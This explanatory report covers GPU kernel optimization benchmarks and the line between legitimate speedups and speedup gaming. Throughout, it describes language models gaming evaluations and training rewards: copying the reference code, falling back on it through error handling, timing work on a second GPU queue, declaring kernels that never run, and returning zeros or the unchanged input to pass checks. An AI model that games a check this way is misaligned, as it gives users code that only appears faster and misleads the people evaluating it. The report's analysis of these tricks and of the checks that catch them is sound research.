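# Where legitimate code optimization ends and speedup gaming begins

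## What a speedup measures and why some are disputed

Code optimization means changing a program so that it does the same job in less time or with fewer resources. Programmers usually report the gain as a speedup, which is the running time of a baseline, normally the old code, divided by that of the new code. If the old code takes 2 milliseconds and the new code takes 1, the speedup is 2x. Speedup gaming means raising that number without delivering the improvement the person who set the task wanted. Telling the two apart has become a practical problem because language models now write performance-critical code, and automatic programs time and score it. Most of the cases in this report involve GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor and carry out one or a few operations, such as matrix multiplication.

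People dispute speedups even on very small tasks. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, packages each piece of a network as a module. The module below, abbreviated from a benchmark problem, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, halves the result, adds up each row and scales the sums. The solver must return a faster module that produces the same outputs.

```python
class Model(nn.Module):
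    def forward(self, x):
        h = x @ self.weight.T
        h = h / 2
        h = h.sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)
        return h * self.scale
```

Evaluators accept a submission that does all four steps in a single kernel. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab blog post that introduced the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote such a kernel and that it ran about three times as fast as the original. Another submission moves the computation onto a second queue of GPU work while the timer measures only the first, so the timer stops before the work is finished. Any evaluator who notices will reject it. A third submission hands the multiplication to cuBLAS, a library of tuned matrix routines from the chip maker NVIDIA. The outputs are right and the measured time is accurate, but people disagree about whether the solver has done the task.

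### Where the time goes on a GPU

A GPU keeps its tensors (arrays of numbers) in a large, comparatively slow memory. A kernel reads them, does arithmetic on them and writes the results back. Either the memory traffic or the arithmetic can be the bottleneck. According to Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), NVIDIA's A100 chip can load about 400 billion 32-bit numbers per second but perform about 20 trillion operations in the same time. A kernel that only doubles each number therefore spends nearly all its time moving data. When Horace He timed a kernel that doubled each number repeatedly, the running time did not noticeably rise until the kernel was doing 64 multiplications per number.

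NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* puts this as a formula. If memory access and arithmetic overlap, then

time ≈ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic rate).

Whether memory or arithmetic limits an operation's speed depends on how many calculations it does per byte moved. On the older V100 chip, the dividing line is about 139 calculations per byte for data that comes from main memory. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does 0.25 per byte, so memory limits it. A large linear layer (a multiplication by a weight matrix) does 315 per byte on a batch of 512 inputs, so arithmetic limits it. On a single input, the same layer does only about 1 per byte, so memory limits it.

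By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which launches a separate kernel for each operation. In the module above, the multiplication writes its whole result to memory, the halving step reads it and writes it again, and so on. Fusion merges the operations into one kernel and keeps the intermediate values on the chip. For a cosine of a cosine, Horace He counts four reads and writes of the tensor without fusion and two with it, so the fused version takes half the time. Eager mode cannot fuse operations because it runs each one before receiving the next. PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, examines the whole sequence before fusing what its rules cover.

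Fusion does little for a kernel whose speed is already limited by arithmetic. A large matrix multiplication depends instead on how well the arithmetic is organized, and PyTorch is hard to beat there because it calls vendor libraries, cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for convolution (the sliding-filter operation common in image networks). Eager mode is therefore easy to beat on a chain of simple operations but hard to beat on a single large multiplication, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

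### Number formats

Arithmetic is also faster on numbers with fewer bits. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range, and mantissa bits that set its precision. With m mantissa bits, the next representable number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻ᵐ.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap above 1 | A100 arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1x |
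| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.00098 | 8x |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 16x |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 16x |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | – |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | – |

BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but gives up precision, while FP16 has more precision than BF16 but less range, as NVIDIA's documentation for its Transformer Engine library explains. The two versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2, reach only ±448 and ±57,344 respectively, according to NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*, and both need extra scaling factors to cover the values in a real tensor.

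Unlike the other formats, TF32 is used only inside the multiplication, and the tensors stay in FP32 in memory. Tensor Cores, the GPU's special units for matrix multiplication, round the inputs to TF32, multiply them and add up the products in FP32, as NVIDIA describes in its introduction to the format. Only matrix multiplications and convolutions benefit from this. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives TF32 a 19-bit mantissa. The whole format has 19 bits, made up of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision* also gives ten mantissa bits. By default, PyTorch multiplies FP32 matrices in full FP32, but a user can switch on TF32 with one line of code.

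### KernelBench and its scores

Much of the evidence on disputed speedups comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and its revisions. The benchmark has 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences that invite fusion (Level 2) and 50 complete networks (Level 3). For each problem, the model receives the reference implementation (a class named Model) and a function named get_inputs that generates the test inputs, so it has the exact dimensions of every tensor and the distribution the values will be drawn from. It has to return a class named ModelNew. The instructions in the prompt are to write custom CUDA kernels (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs), but they give the model "complete freedom" over which operators to replace.

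The harness, meaning the program that runs, checks and times a submission, feeds both classes five random inputs of the same fixed shape. The benchmark's tolerance is 0.01, both absolute and relative. In PyTorch's usual form of this test, an output y passes against a reference value r if |y − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01·|r|. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calls this tolerance generous and says it leaves room for lower precision and different algorithms. The lab fixed the input shapes because it wanted kernels specialized to particular sizes.

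Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each and reached the same verdicts as with five inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, and the other 50 failed every time. This is fair evidence that the five-input check catches ordinary bugs. It is little evidence that the check catches code that exploits the input distribution, because more draws from the same distribution would not expose such code.

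For timing, the harness does three warm-up runs and averages 100 measured ones. The benchmark's main score, fast_p, is the share of problems on which the model's code is both correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[correctᵢ and speedupᵢ > p]

Here N is the number of problems, and the bracketed term is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. So fast₀ is the share of solutions that are correct, and fast₁ is the share that also beat the baseline. In early 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a fast₁ of 12%, 36% and 2% on the three levels with one attempt per problem. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five attempts per problem, and it beat a more demanding baseline on 53% of the problems overall.

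A threshold score counts a speedup of 1.01x the same as one of 300x. Researchers who want the size of the gains usually report the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n speedups. It suits ratios because a 2x gain and a 0.5x loss cancel to 1x, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25x. It also reduces the effect of extreme values, but they can still distort the result. If three problems have speedups of 0.9x, 1.1x and 1.0x, both averages are about 1x. Replacing the 1.0x with 374x, which Zhang and colleagues report for a kernel that did no work, raises the geometric mean to 7.2x and the ordinary average to 125x. Over 250 problems, the same result would raise the geometric mean by only 2.4% but add about 1.5 to the ordinary average, so kernels that only match PyTorch's speed would appear to run about two and a half times as fast on average.

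Even accurate timing can measure the wrong thing. In the original KernelBench problem set, dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 problems ran for only microseconds on an H100 chip, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time it spent computing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged the tensors, which raised the ReLU problem's runtime from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

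### False times, wrong outputs and contested methods

The same revision lists the forms of "reward hacking" that its makers had seen, including faulty timing and kernels that compute nothing. The list also includes calls to PyTorch's own operators or to cuBLAS, which the lab says sidestep the challenge. These forms differ in what is wrong with them and in what evidence would prove it.

A **false time** means the clock did not cover the work, as with the second queue in the opening example. Evaluators can often spot one by calculating the hardware limit, the shortest time that the chip's peak rates allow. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab does this for the product of two 4096×4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Moving the three matrices once takes only about 0.03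 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, and a shorter reported time means something is wrong.

With a **wrong output**, the code does not compute what the reference computes, and the check misses it. Some submissions compute nothing and return memory that still holds the reference implementation's answer. Another example is the 374x kernel, which GPT-5.5 wrote for the ReLU problem. When the input tensor had the exact shape used in the test, the kernel returned its input unchanged. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and every test input was zero or positive, so the kernel passed, but it would have failed the check if the input had contained one negative number.

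A **contested method** is one that someone objects to even though the reported time is accurate and the output is acceptable. The cuBLAS submission is the clearest example. The rest of this report covers disputes of this kind, which measurement alone cannot settle because the parties agree on the measurements but disagree about what the task was.

The size of a speedup is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. One Level 1 problem multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and performs the whole multiplication. Several models noticed that the answer is just each row of the second matrix times one number, and their kernels ran more than 12 times as fast. Ouyang and colleagues present this as a good algorithmic improvement, and they are right, because the identity holds for every possible input.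 But a check against the hardware limit would wrongly flag it if the limit were calculated for the full multiplication. At the sizes in the BF16 example, the full multiplication requires at least 0.138 milliseconds, while scaling the rows means reading one matrix and writing another, which could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds. The limit has to be calculated from the work the problem needs, and deciding what work that is requires a judgment about the task.

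### When the speedup is a training reward

On a leaderboard, a misjudged case distorts one score. In reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, it changes what the model does next. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model this way on 180 KernelBench problems. Each kernel earned the score

S = 0.3 · 1[correct] + (T_baseline / T_kernel) · 1[correct].

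A submission that calls the PyTorch reference is correct and runs at 1x, so it scores about 1.3, while a serious attempt with one bug scores zero. In early experiments, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often copied the reference, inherited its method or wrapped it in error-handling code. The training method made this worse because it compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy scores nearly four standard deviations above the mean, and training pushes the model strongly toward copying.

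QwQ-32B, a more capable model, did this more subtly. On Level 2 problems, it fused trivial steps such as ReLU and left the compute-intensive convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving a score of zero to any response that contained a PyTorch functional operator. Under this rule, training still raised the share of test problems with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup over eager mode from 0.53x to 1.10x.

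The ban makes sense for a project that wants a model to write CUDA, but it would penalize good engineering in a project that wants fast code. An engineer may well keep the vendor's convolution, which is hard to beat, and fuse the low-compute steps around it. If that version ran at 1.2x, it would score 1.5 without the ban and zero with it. A handwritten convolution at half the speed of the original scores 0.8, so training would favor the slower program.

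## Calling a vendor library instead of writing the kernel

Baronio and colleagues had a clear purpose for their ban. Library calls become contentious when the people who set the task have been less clear. The best-known example is KernelBench, where the makers have taken two positions that appear to conflict.

### What benchmark makers ask for

In the 2025 paper, Ouyang and colleagues allowed any programming language, and their prompt let the model replace some operators "and leave others unchanged". In the notes to version 0.1, however, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists calls to PyTorch or cuBLAS first among reward hacks, because a model that makes them "skips writing raw CUDA kernels". Kernels that the model writes but never calls are second.

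The two positions mostly concern different submissions. The lab objects to code with no kernel of its own, while the prompt permits code that mixes custom kernels with original operators. A Level 1 problem has only one operation, so if cuBLAS performs it, there is no kernel left to write. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted new kernels for that operation because cuBLAS is closed source and an open kernel of similar speed would be useful to other people. On Level 2, the prompt permits a cuBLAS multiplication followed by a custom kernel for the remaining steps. Neither text specifies how much the custom part has to contribute.

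The evaluation group METR accepted solutions whether or not the model had written the kernel itself. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) used a modified version of KernelBench and prompted an agent to use PyTorch, CUDA or Triton, a Python-like language for writing GPU kernels. Of the best solutions, 80% used Triton or CUDA, and the rest used only PyTorch. The best Triton and CUDA solutions were significantly faster than the best PyTorch ones. The 80% figure is weak evidence that the model wrote the main computation, since a solution can use Triton for one step and leave the multiplication to PyTorch. But METR wanted to know how much models could speed up machine-learning work. It estimated that optimizing a program with OpenAI's o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of running on an H100, and that estimate is the same whether the model or a library supplied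 the multiplication.

Other benchmark makers do care who wrote the kernel. Wafer's *Introducing KernelArena* lists "calling cuBLAS instead of writing CUDA" among reward hacks, right after kernels that return their input unchanged, even though a cuBLAS call does perform the computation. Such a rule may put the target out of reach. The company Turing avoids this problem in KernelQuest, its benchmark of Triton kernels, by setting each target at a speedup that an engineer's own Triton solution has already reached on the same GPU.

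Authorship is also a matter of degree. A programmer can assemble a matrix multiplication from CUTLASS, a set of NVIDIA code templates, choosing details such as the number format and block size. The KernelBench paper lists CUTLASS among the tools a model may use. A few months later, the blog post *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) advertised kernels in "pure CUDA-C", meaning without CUTLASS or Triton. A kernel built from CUTLASS templates would meet the paper's standard but not the blog post's, and a ban that mentions only cuBLAS would allow it.

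### The FP8 problem in KernelBench-Hard

The choice of score can make a library call more or less attractive. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) gave coding agents seven problems on a single NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The first is a matrix multiplication with FP8 inputs, tested at eight sizes. NVIDIA's cublasLt, the more configurable interface to cuBLAS, already provides FP8 multiplication, so a submission could consist of little more than the code that calls it.

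Instead of dividing by a PyTorch baseline, Arledge scores each correct submission by how close it comes to the hardware limit:

peak_fraction = geometric mean over sizes of (achieved throughput / hardware peak)

This prevents a slow baseline from inflating the result, but it gives full credit for the vendor's work. If NVIDIA's routine runs at 70% of the hardware peak and the reference already calls it, a submission that wraps the same routine has a speedup of about 1x. That submission gains nothing on a benchmark that counts only improvements, but it scores 0.7 under Arledge's formula. A handwritten kernel that reaches half the peak scores 0.5 under the same formula.

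Arledge says a problem has a "rubric leak" when the easiest path to a high score is something other than writing a fast, correct kernel. A bare cublasLt wrapper is such a path, because the solver writes no kernel, even if the wrapper's output and timing are faultless. The leak that Arledge documents for this problem is a different one, a precision shortcut in which agents compute in BF16 instead of FP8. Neither the correctness test nor the timer can detect a wrapper, so someone has to read the code. In a funding application on Manifund, Arledge reports putting every result through a "judge-assisted" audit before posting it, and disqualifying several impressive-looking wins. Vendor code is not off limits in itself, since another of the seven problems, a form of attention, has CUTLASS in its title.

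### Automatic checks for delegated work

Reading every submission is impractical in reinforcement learning, so developers have tried to use the training reward to require that models write the kernel themselves. Baronio and colleagues' prompt for Kevin asks for "raw CUDA kernels" and forbids PyTorch's torch.nn module, except for storing parameters and similar housekeeping. Their checks reject PyTorch's layers and functional operators, and also give zero reward to any response that contains the Python keywords *try*, *except* or *pass*. In early experiments, models had used those keywords to fall back on the reference implementation or inherit from it.

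AutoTriton's developers trained the model to write Triton and gave a score of zero to code without the @triton.jit marker that declares a Triton kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released model in *Dr. Kernel* and still found cheating in about 10% of its Level 1 solutions, such as declaring a kernel and never calling it. TritonRL's developers relied on a language model to judge whether code was cheating, which Liu and colleagues criticize as imprecise.

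Liu and colleagues use a harness that records every Triton kernel a submission launches and marks the submission as incorrect if it launches none. The harness runs the code in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one submission had skipped the real computation in training mode, which is the default. Without this check, their model stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

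Each rule can reject sound work or miss delegated work:

| Rule | Sound work it can reject | Delegated work it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin: no PyTorch layers, no *try*, *except* or *pass* | A fused kernel after PyTorch's own convolution; a working kernel with a safety fallback | A multiplication written as `a @ b`; a cuBLAS call inside the CUDA code |
| AutoTriton: the code must declare a Triton kernel | A fast solution in CUDA | A declared kernel that never runs |
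| TritonRL: a language model judges the code | An unusual but real kernel that the judge misreads | A PyTorch call that the judge overlooks |
| Dr. Kernel: at least one Triton kernel must run | A better algorithm written in plain PyTorch | A trivial kernel beside an untouched main operation |

Liu and colleagues observed the misses listed for AutoTriton and Dr. Kernel. The other entries follow from the rules as their makers describe them, and a stricter implementation might avoid some of them.

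The diagonal-matrix problem from the previous section shows how costly a wrong rejection could be. PyTorch can express the row scaling behind those 12x kernels in one line:

```python
return a.unsqueeze(1) * B    # instead of torch.diag(a) @ B
```

This should capture much of the gain, and it is correct for every input. The Dr. Kernel check would still label it incorrect because it launches no Triton kernel. Withholding the reward makes sense in a project meant to teach Triton, but the labels will mislead anyone who later reads them as a measure of correctness.

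### Lazy optimization and a worked example

A model can satisfy the Dr. Kernel check by writing one unimportant kernel, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so even eliminating that time would barely have sped up the program. In a better solution, which fused more of the work, the model's own kernels accounted for 86.15% of GPU time. The pattern also shows up in AutoTriton's Level 2 scores, where 30.6% of solutions were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

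A small share of the running time does not prove laziness, however. Take a program that needs 100 milliseconds, of which 80 go to a matrix multiplication and 20 to a series of simple steps. The author leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS and fuses the rest into a kernel that is three times as fast:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    h = x @ self.weight.T     # PyTorch passes this to cuBLAS: 80 ms
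    return fused_tail(h)      # the author's kernel: 20 ms becomes 6.7 ms
```

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a fraction f of the running time becomes k times as fast:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k) = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/3) ≈ 1.15

The author deserves credit for the full 1.15x speedup, because the baseline also called cuBLAS and the 13.3 milliseconds saved all come from the new kernel. It would be fair to claim a 3x speedup on the simple steps or 1.15x on the program, but not to present the result as evidence of skill at matrix multiplication, since the speed of that step is NVIDIA's work. If the new code also switches the multiplication to TF32, part of the gain comes from a one-line setting rather than the new kernel.

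The author also has little more to gain by speeding up the simple steps. If those steps took no time, the speedup would be 1.25x, and to reach 1.2x the author would have to make them six times as fast. A threshold of 1.2x would reject this kernel along with the low-effort ones.

### Rewarding the share of running time

To discourage lazy optimization, Liu and colleagues added a term to the reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. A correct submission earns

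R = 1 + speedup + T_generated / T_total,

with the speedup capped at 3, and an incorrect one earns zero. They also filter the training data by that share. A submission is dropped if the share is 30% or less, kept if it is at least 40%, and kept with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 in between.

Applied to the 100-millisecond program, the formula gives the following rewards:

| Version | Time | Speedup | Share in own kernels | Reward |
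|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS multiplication, fused steps | 86.7 ms | 1.15x | 8% | 2.23 |
| Handwritten multiplication as fast as cuBLAS, fused steps | 86.7 ms | 1.15x | 100% | 3.15 |
| Handwritten multiplication at half that speed, fused steps | 166.7 ms | 0.60x | 100% | 2.60 |

The third program is slower than the original but scores higher than the first. The cuBLAS version would outscore a fully handwritten version only if the handwritten one were more than four times as slow as the original. The filter strengthens the bias because it always removes a submission with an 8% share.

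Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates because the share can never exceed 1, which should keep the model from writing slow code just to cover more of the program. The arithmetic shows that this protection fails when a library already does most of the work well. Even so, adding the reward term and the filter substantially raised the proportion of solutions at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. That measure uses the whole program's running time, so slow handwritten code cannot improve it. With their full training method, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 5.6% to 20.0% on Level 2.

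A custom matrix multiplication can help even if it is no faster than cuBLAS, because it can apply the simple steps before writing its result to memory. In the 100-millisecond program, the author's kernel has to read all of cuBLAS's output back from memory before applying those steps.

### When the library call is the skill

cublasLt can avoid part of that memory traffic too. It offers epilogues, which are simple final steps such as adding a bias or applying ReLU that the library performs before it stores the product. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, treat their use as an advanced technique that a model should learn. StitchCUDA divides the work among three agents that plan, write and verify the code. In one example, the planner tells the coder to replace the multiplications in three layers with "fused cublaslt epilogues".

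Li and colleagues accept calls to NVIDIA's libraries but still count PyTorch-only code as reward hacking. This distinction is reasonable because copying the PyTorch call leaves the program unchanged, whereas moving a ReLU into a library call's epilogue removes a separate kernel and a round trip to memory. NVIDIA wrote the code that runs, but the programmer has to know that the option exists and arrange the program to use it.

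A language model grades each submission from 1 to 5 on four criteria: avoiding hacks, use of advanced CUDA techniques, coverage of the program's operations, and compliance with instructions. Li and colleagues rescale the total to a number r between −0.5 and 0.5 and use it to adjust the reward for a correct program:

R = min((speedup + 0.3) · (1 + λr), R_max)

Here λ sets the weight of the grades and R_max caps the reward. A separate flag for serious hacking reduces the reward to zero. Because the grades multiply the speed term, good grades raise the reward for slow code less than they do under the Dr. Kernel formula. If the cuBLAS version of the 100-millisecond program received the middle grade on every criterion, the half-speed handwritten version would need perfect grades and a λ above 1.2 to earn a higher reward.

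The method still depends on the grader's judgment. A grader may mark down a sensible program for covering too few operations, or may credit a cublasLt call as advanced technique when it does only what PyTorch already did. Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.5x over eager mode on complete networks, 2.73 times the speedup of a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing cuBLAS, because StitchCUDA also has the planning and verifying agents.

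### Whether rewriting cuBLAS is worth the effort

Replacing cuBLAS is usually a poor use of time for an engineer who only needs a faster program. Early attempts by language models support this. When Ouyang and colleagues showed OpenAI's o1 examples of optimized kernels, the model divided the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory on 77% of the Level 1 matrix-multiplication problems. The kernels became faster but were still slower than PyTorch because they did not use Tensor Cores. DeepSeek-V3 made 100 attempts at each of 34 convolution problems and produced no correct kernels.

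Models improved quickly, but the gain from beating the library at its strongest operation can be small. One of the "pure CUDA-C" kernels of May 2025 multiplied two 4096×4096 matrices at 101.3% of the speed of PyTorch's FP32 version on an L40S chip. The rules allowed lower precision, so the comparison may not be fair. An improvement of that size would save about 1 millisecond in the 100-millisecond program, compared with 13.3 milliseconds from fusing the simple steps.

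Vendor libraries are weaker in some cases, however. The same blog post reports a convolution at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed, for an input with only three channels and a large 11×11 filter. Kevin also wrote its own three-dimensional convolution and fused it with three simple functions. The first version ran at 1.06x and a later one at 0.61x, but the program reached 1.93x by the seventh attempt. If the rules had let the model keep PyTorch's convolution, it might have stopped searching early. Part of the gain may come from the fusion, so the result does not prove that Kevin's convolution is faster than NVIDIA's.

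The strongest reason to insist on handwritten kernels is that the skill matters most where no good library exists. A benchmark score earned by calling cuBLAS cannot show whether a model could write a matrix multiplication kernel for a new chip, or a new kind of attention for an existing one. Even expert code does not always carry over to new hardware. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, lost 47% of its hardware utilization when moved from the A100 to the H100, and that FlashAttention-3, written for the H100, is an entirely different algorithm.

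People also seem to find room to beat cuBLAS itself on new hardware. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) presents matrix-multiplication kernels for NVIDIA's B200 that "surpass or match" cuBLAS in BF16 and in newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The blogger cudaforfun, in *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, explains how to build a kernel for the 4-bit format, in which each block of 16 values shares a scale factor that the Tensor Cores apply directly. Both target Blackwell chips, which need kernels structured differently from those for the previous generation, so cuBLAS may have had less time to mature on them. Researchers have also trained models to beat cuBLAS. Li and colleagues describe one such system, CUDA-L2, which specializes in half-precision matrix multiplication. Where a handwritten kernel beats cuBLAS at the same precision, the authorship rule doesn't leave the user with slower code,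 and a reward for speed alone already favors writing the kernel.

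## Removing operations the benchmark problem did not need

A solver can also save time by skipping any part of a computation that has no effect on the answer. The row-scaling kernels for the diagonal-matrix problem, for example, skipped all the multiplications by zero. In a few KernelBench problems, the whole network has no effect on the answer, and a solver who notices this can skip all of it.

### Two problems that always output zero

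Problem 80 of Level 2 multiplies its input by a weight matrix, takes the largest value in each row, subtracts a mean and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In abbreviated form:

```python
x = self.gemm(x)                               # B rows, N columns
x = torch.max(x, dim=1, keepdim=True).values   # B rows, 1 column
x = x - x.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)            # always zero
return F.gelu(x)
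```

The max leaves one number m in each row. The mean of a single number is that number, so subtracting the mean gives m − m = 0. GELU(x) equals x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so GELU(0) = 0 · ½ = 0. The output is therefore 0 for any input and any weights.

Problem 83 runs a three-dimensional convolution and a normalization step, then applies three more operations. The first replaces each value v with min(v, 0), so nothing is above zero. The second clamps the values to the range from 0 to 1, which raises everything below zero to zero. The last is dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training and scales up the others, so the output is still all zeros. In both problems the only exceptions are infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation), because ∞ − ∞ is NaN.

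GPT-5.5 recognized both identities and returned a tensor of zeros. It did the same on problem 23. Zhang and colleagues measured speedups of 34x on problem 80, 235x on problem 83 and 71x on problem 23. Their baselines of 0.386, 4.27 and 1.54 milliseconds imply running times of about 11, 18 and 22 microseconds, roughly the time it takes to launch a trivial GPU operation, though they describe such answers as taking nanoseconds.

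A model-written kernel for problem 83, posted online as *2.83. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization and Post-Processing*, calculates how large the convolution's output would be and fills that much memory with zeros, for a speedup of 21x. In the accompanying reasoning, the model wrote that this "practically achieves the theoretical optimum". The kernel is correct for the problem's constants but not in general, because the function takes the lower and upper bounds as arguments and uses neither. If the minimum and the clamp both used 0.5 as their bound, the reference would produce 0.5 everywhere before dropout, but this kernel would still produce zeros.

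Zhang and colleagues exclude problems 23, 80 and 83 from KernelBench-Verified. The benchmark's hidden tests change only the inputs, so they cannot catch a kernel that returns zeros when zero is the right answer for every input. Putting the three results back would raise GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on Level 2 from 0.85x to about 0.98x, making kernels that are slower than PyTorch on average look almost as fast.

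### Group normalization followed by a mean

According to Zhang and colleagues, all three problems output zero "regardless of input data or weights". That holds for problems 80 and 83 but not for problem 23, which applies a three-dimensional convolution and group normalization (GroupNorm), then averages each example's values into one number.

A convolution produces several channels, each a separate map of features, and GroupNorm divides them into groups. For each example and group, it calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of all the values, then transforms each value x in channel c:

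y = γ_c · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_c

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own scale γ_c and shift β_c, which are learned in training. PyTorch starts every scale at 1 and every shift at 0. With those values, the outputs in each group have a mean of zero. Zhang and colleagues' derivation only subtracts the group mean and leaves out the scale and shift, although a GroupNorm kernel they print for another problem includes both.

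A group of two channels with one value each shows the difference. If the values are 1 and 3, then μ = 2 and σ = 1, and the normalized values are −1 and 1 (ignoring ε). If the values are 3 and 1, the signs swap.

| Scales | Shifts | Output for (1, 3) | Mean | Output for (3, 1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.9, 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1, −0.7 | 0.2 |
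| 1, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 0.5 | 1, −2 | −0.5 |

Nonzero shifts generally move the mean away from zero but leave it constant. Unequal scales make the mean depend on the input, so the convolution affects the result again. Training normally changes each channel's scale and shift by different amounts, so the mean is generally not zero in a trained network.

GPT-5.5's zeros on problem 23 are therefore correct only for an untrained network. An engineer who swapped in the new module and loaded trained weights would get zeros where the original gave meaningful numbers. KernelBench never loads trained weights, so its check cannot detect the error. Zhang and colleagues also searched automatically for constant outputs, using three random seeds and four input distributions per problem. They took constancy under all four distributions as the sign of "a true algebraic identity". But PyTorch gives GroupNorm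 the same starting values for every seed, so every run used scales of 1 and shifts of 0. The search was good evidence that the output does not depend on the input, but it could not rule out that the output depends on the weights.

Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, an archive of kernels written by language models, contains a version of problem 23 that tests part of this. Sakana AI set every shift to 0.02, with the comment "make sure its nonzero", so a kernel that returned zeros would be off by 0.02, about twice what KernelBench's tolerance allows. One kernel receives the input, the convolution weights and the scales, but uses none of their values and instead returns the average of the shifts. It ran 112 times as fast as PyTorch's eager mode, and the fastest kernel listed for the problem ran 128 times as fast.

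This answer is correct for any shifts, as long as the scales within each group are equal. Sakana AI's version has 16 channels in 8 groups, so each group has two channels, as in the table. If m_g is the average normalized value in the first channel of group g, the average in the second is −m_g, and the exact output is

(1/16) · Σ_g [(γ_g1 − γ_g2) · m_g + β_g1 + β_g2].

With equal scales, the terms containing m_g vanish and only the shifts remain. Setting the scales to random values would keep those terms, and a solver would need statistics of the convolution's output to calculate them. Initializing the weights differently could therefore fix Problem 23, but Problems 80 and 83 would need different operations.

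### Simplifications that still depend on the input

Zhang and colleagues kept three other Level 2 problems, 18, 42 and 44, on which the best models achieved speedups of more than 10x through what the paper calls "genuine algebraic simplification". Their test is whether the output depends on the input. It does in these three problems, so the kernel still has to calculate something.

Problem 18 multiplies a batch of inputs by a weight matrix and adds up each row of the result. It then applies a maximum, an average and a log-sum-exp (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) to the one number left in each row, and all of these return a single number unchanged. The sum can be rearranged. If x is one input and W the weight matrix, then, leaving out the bias,

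Σ_j Σ_k x_k · W_jk = Σ_k x_k · (Σ_j W_jk).

The right-hand side needs only the column sums of W and one multiplication per input value. For B inputs with K values each and N outputs per input, the work falls from B·K·N multiplications to B·K multiplications and about K·N additions. The four-step module that opened the first section has the same structure, so a solver who rearranged its sum could skip the full multiplication. The column sums can be calculated in advance if the weights are fixed, but during training the module has to recalculate them whenever the weights change.

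Problem 44 applies a transposed convolution, multiplies the result by a constant and averages over the whole image twice. The second average does nothing because the first has already reduced each channel to one number. A transposed convolution takes each input pixel, multiplies a small filter by it and adds the scaled copy to the output, moving along by a fixed step, the stride, from one pixel to the next. If the output is large enough to hold every copy, each product of an input value and a filter value lands in exactly one output position. The sum over the output of channel o is then

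Σ_i (sum of input channel i) · (sum of the filter from i to o) + (number of output positions) · bias_o.

Dividing by the number of output positions and multiplying by the constant gives the answer. After adding up each input channel, the kernel needs one multiplication for each pair of input and output channels, whereas the transposed convolution needs one for each pair at every filter position and every pixel. Problem 42 also averages a transposed convolution over the whole image, so the same identity applies to its first steps.

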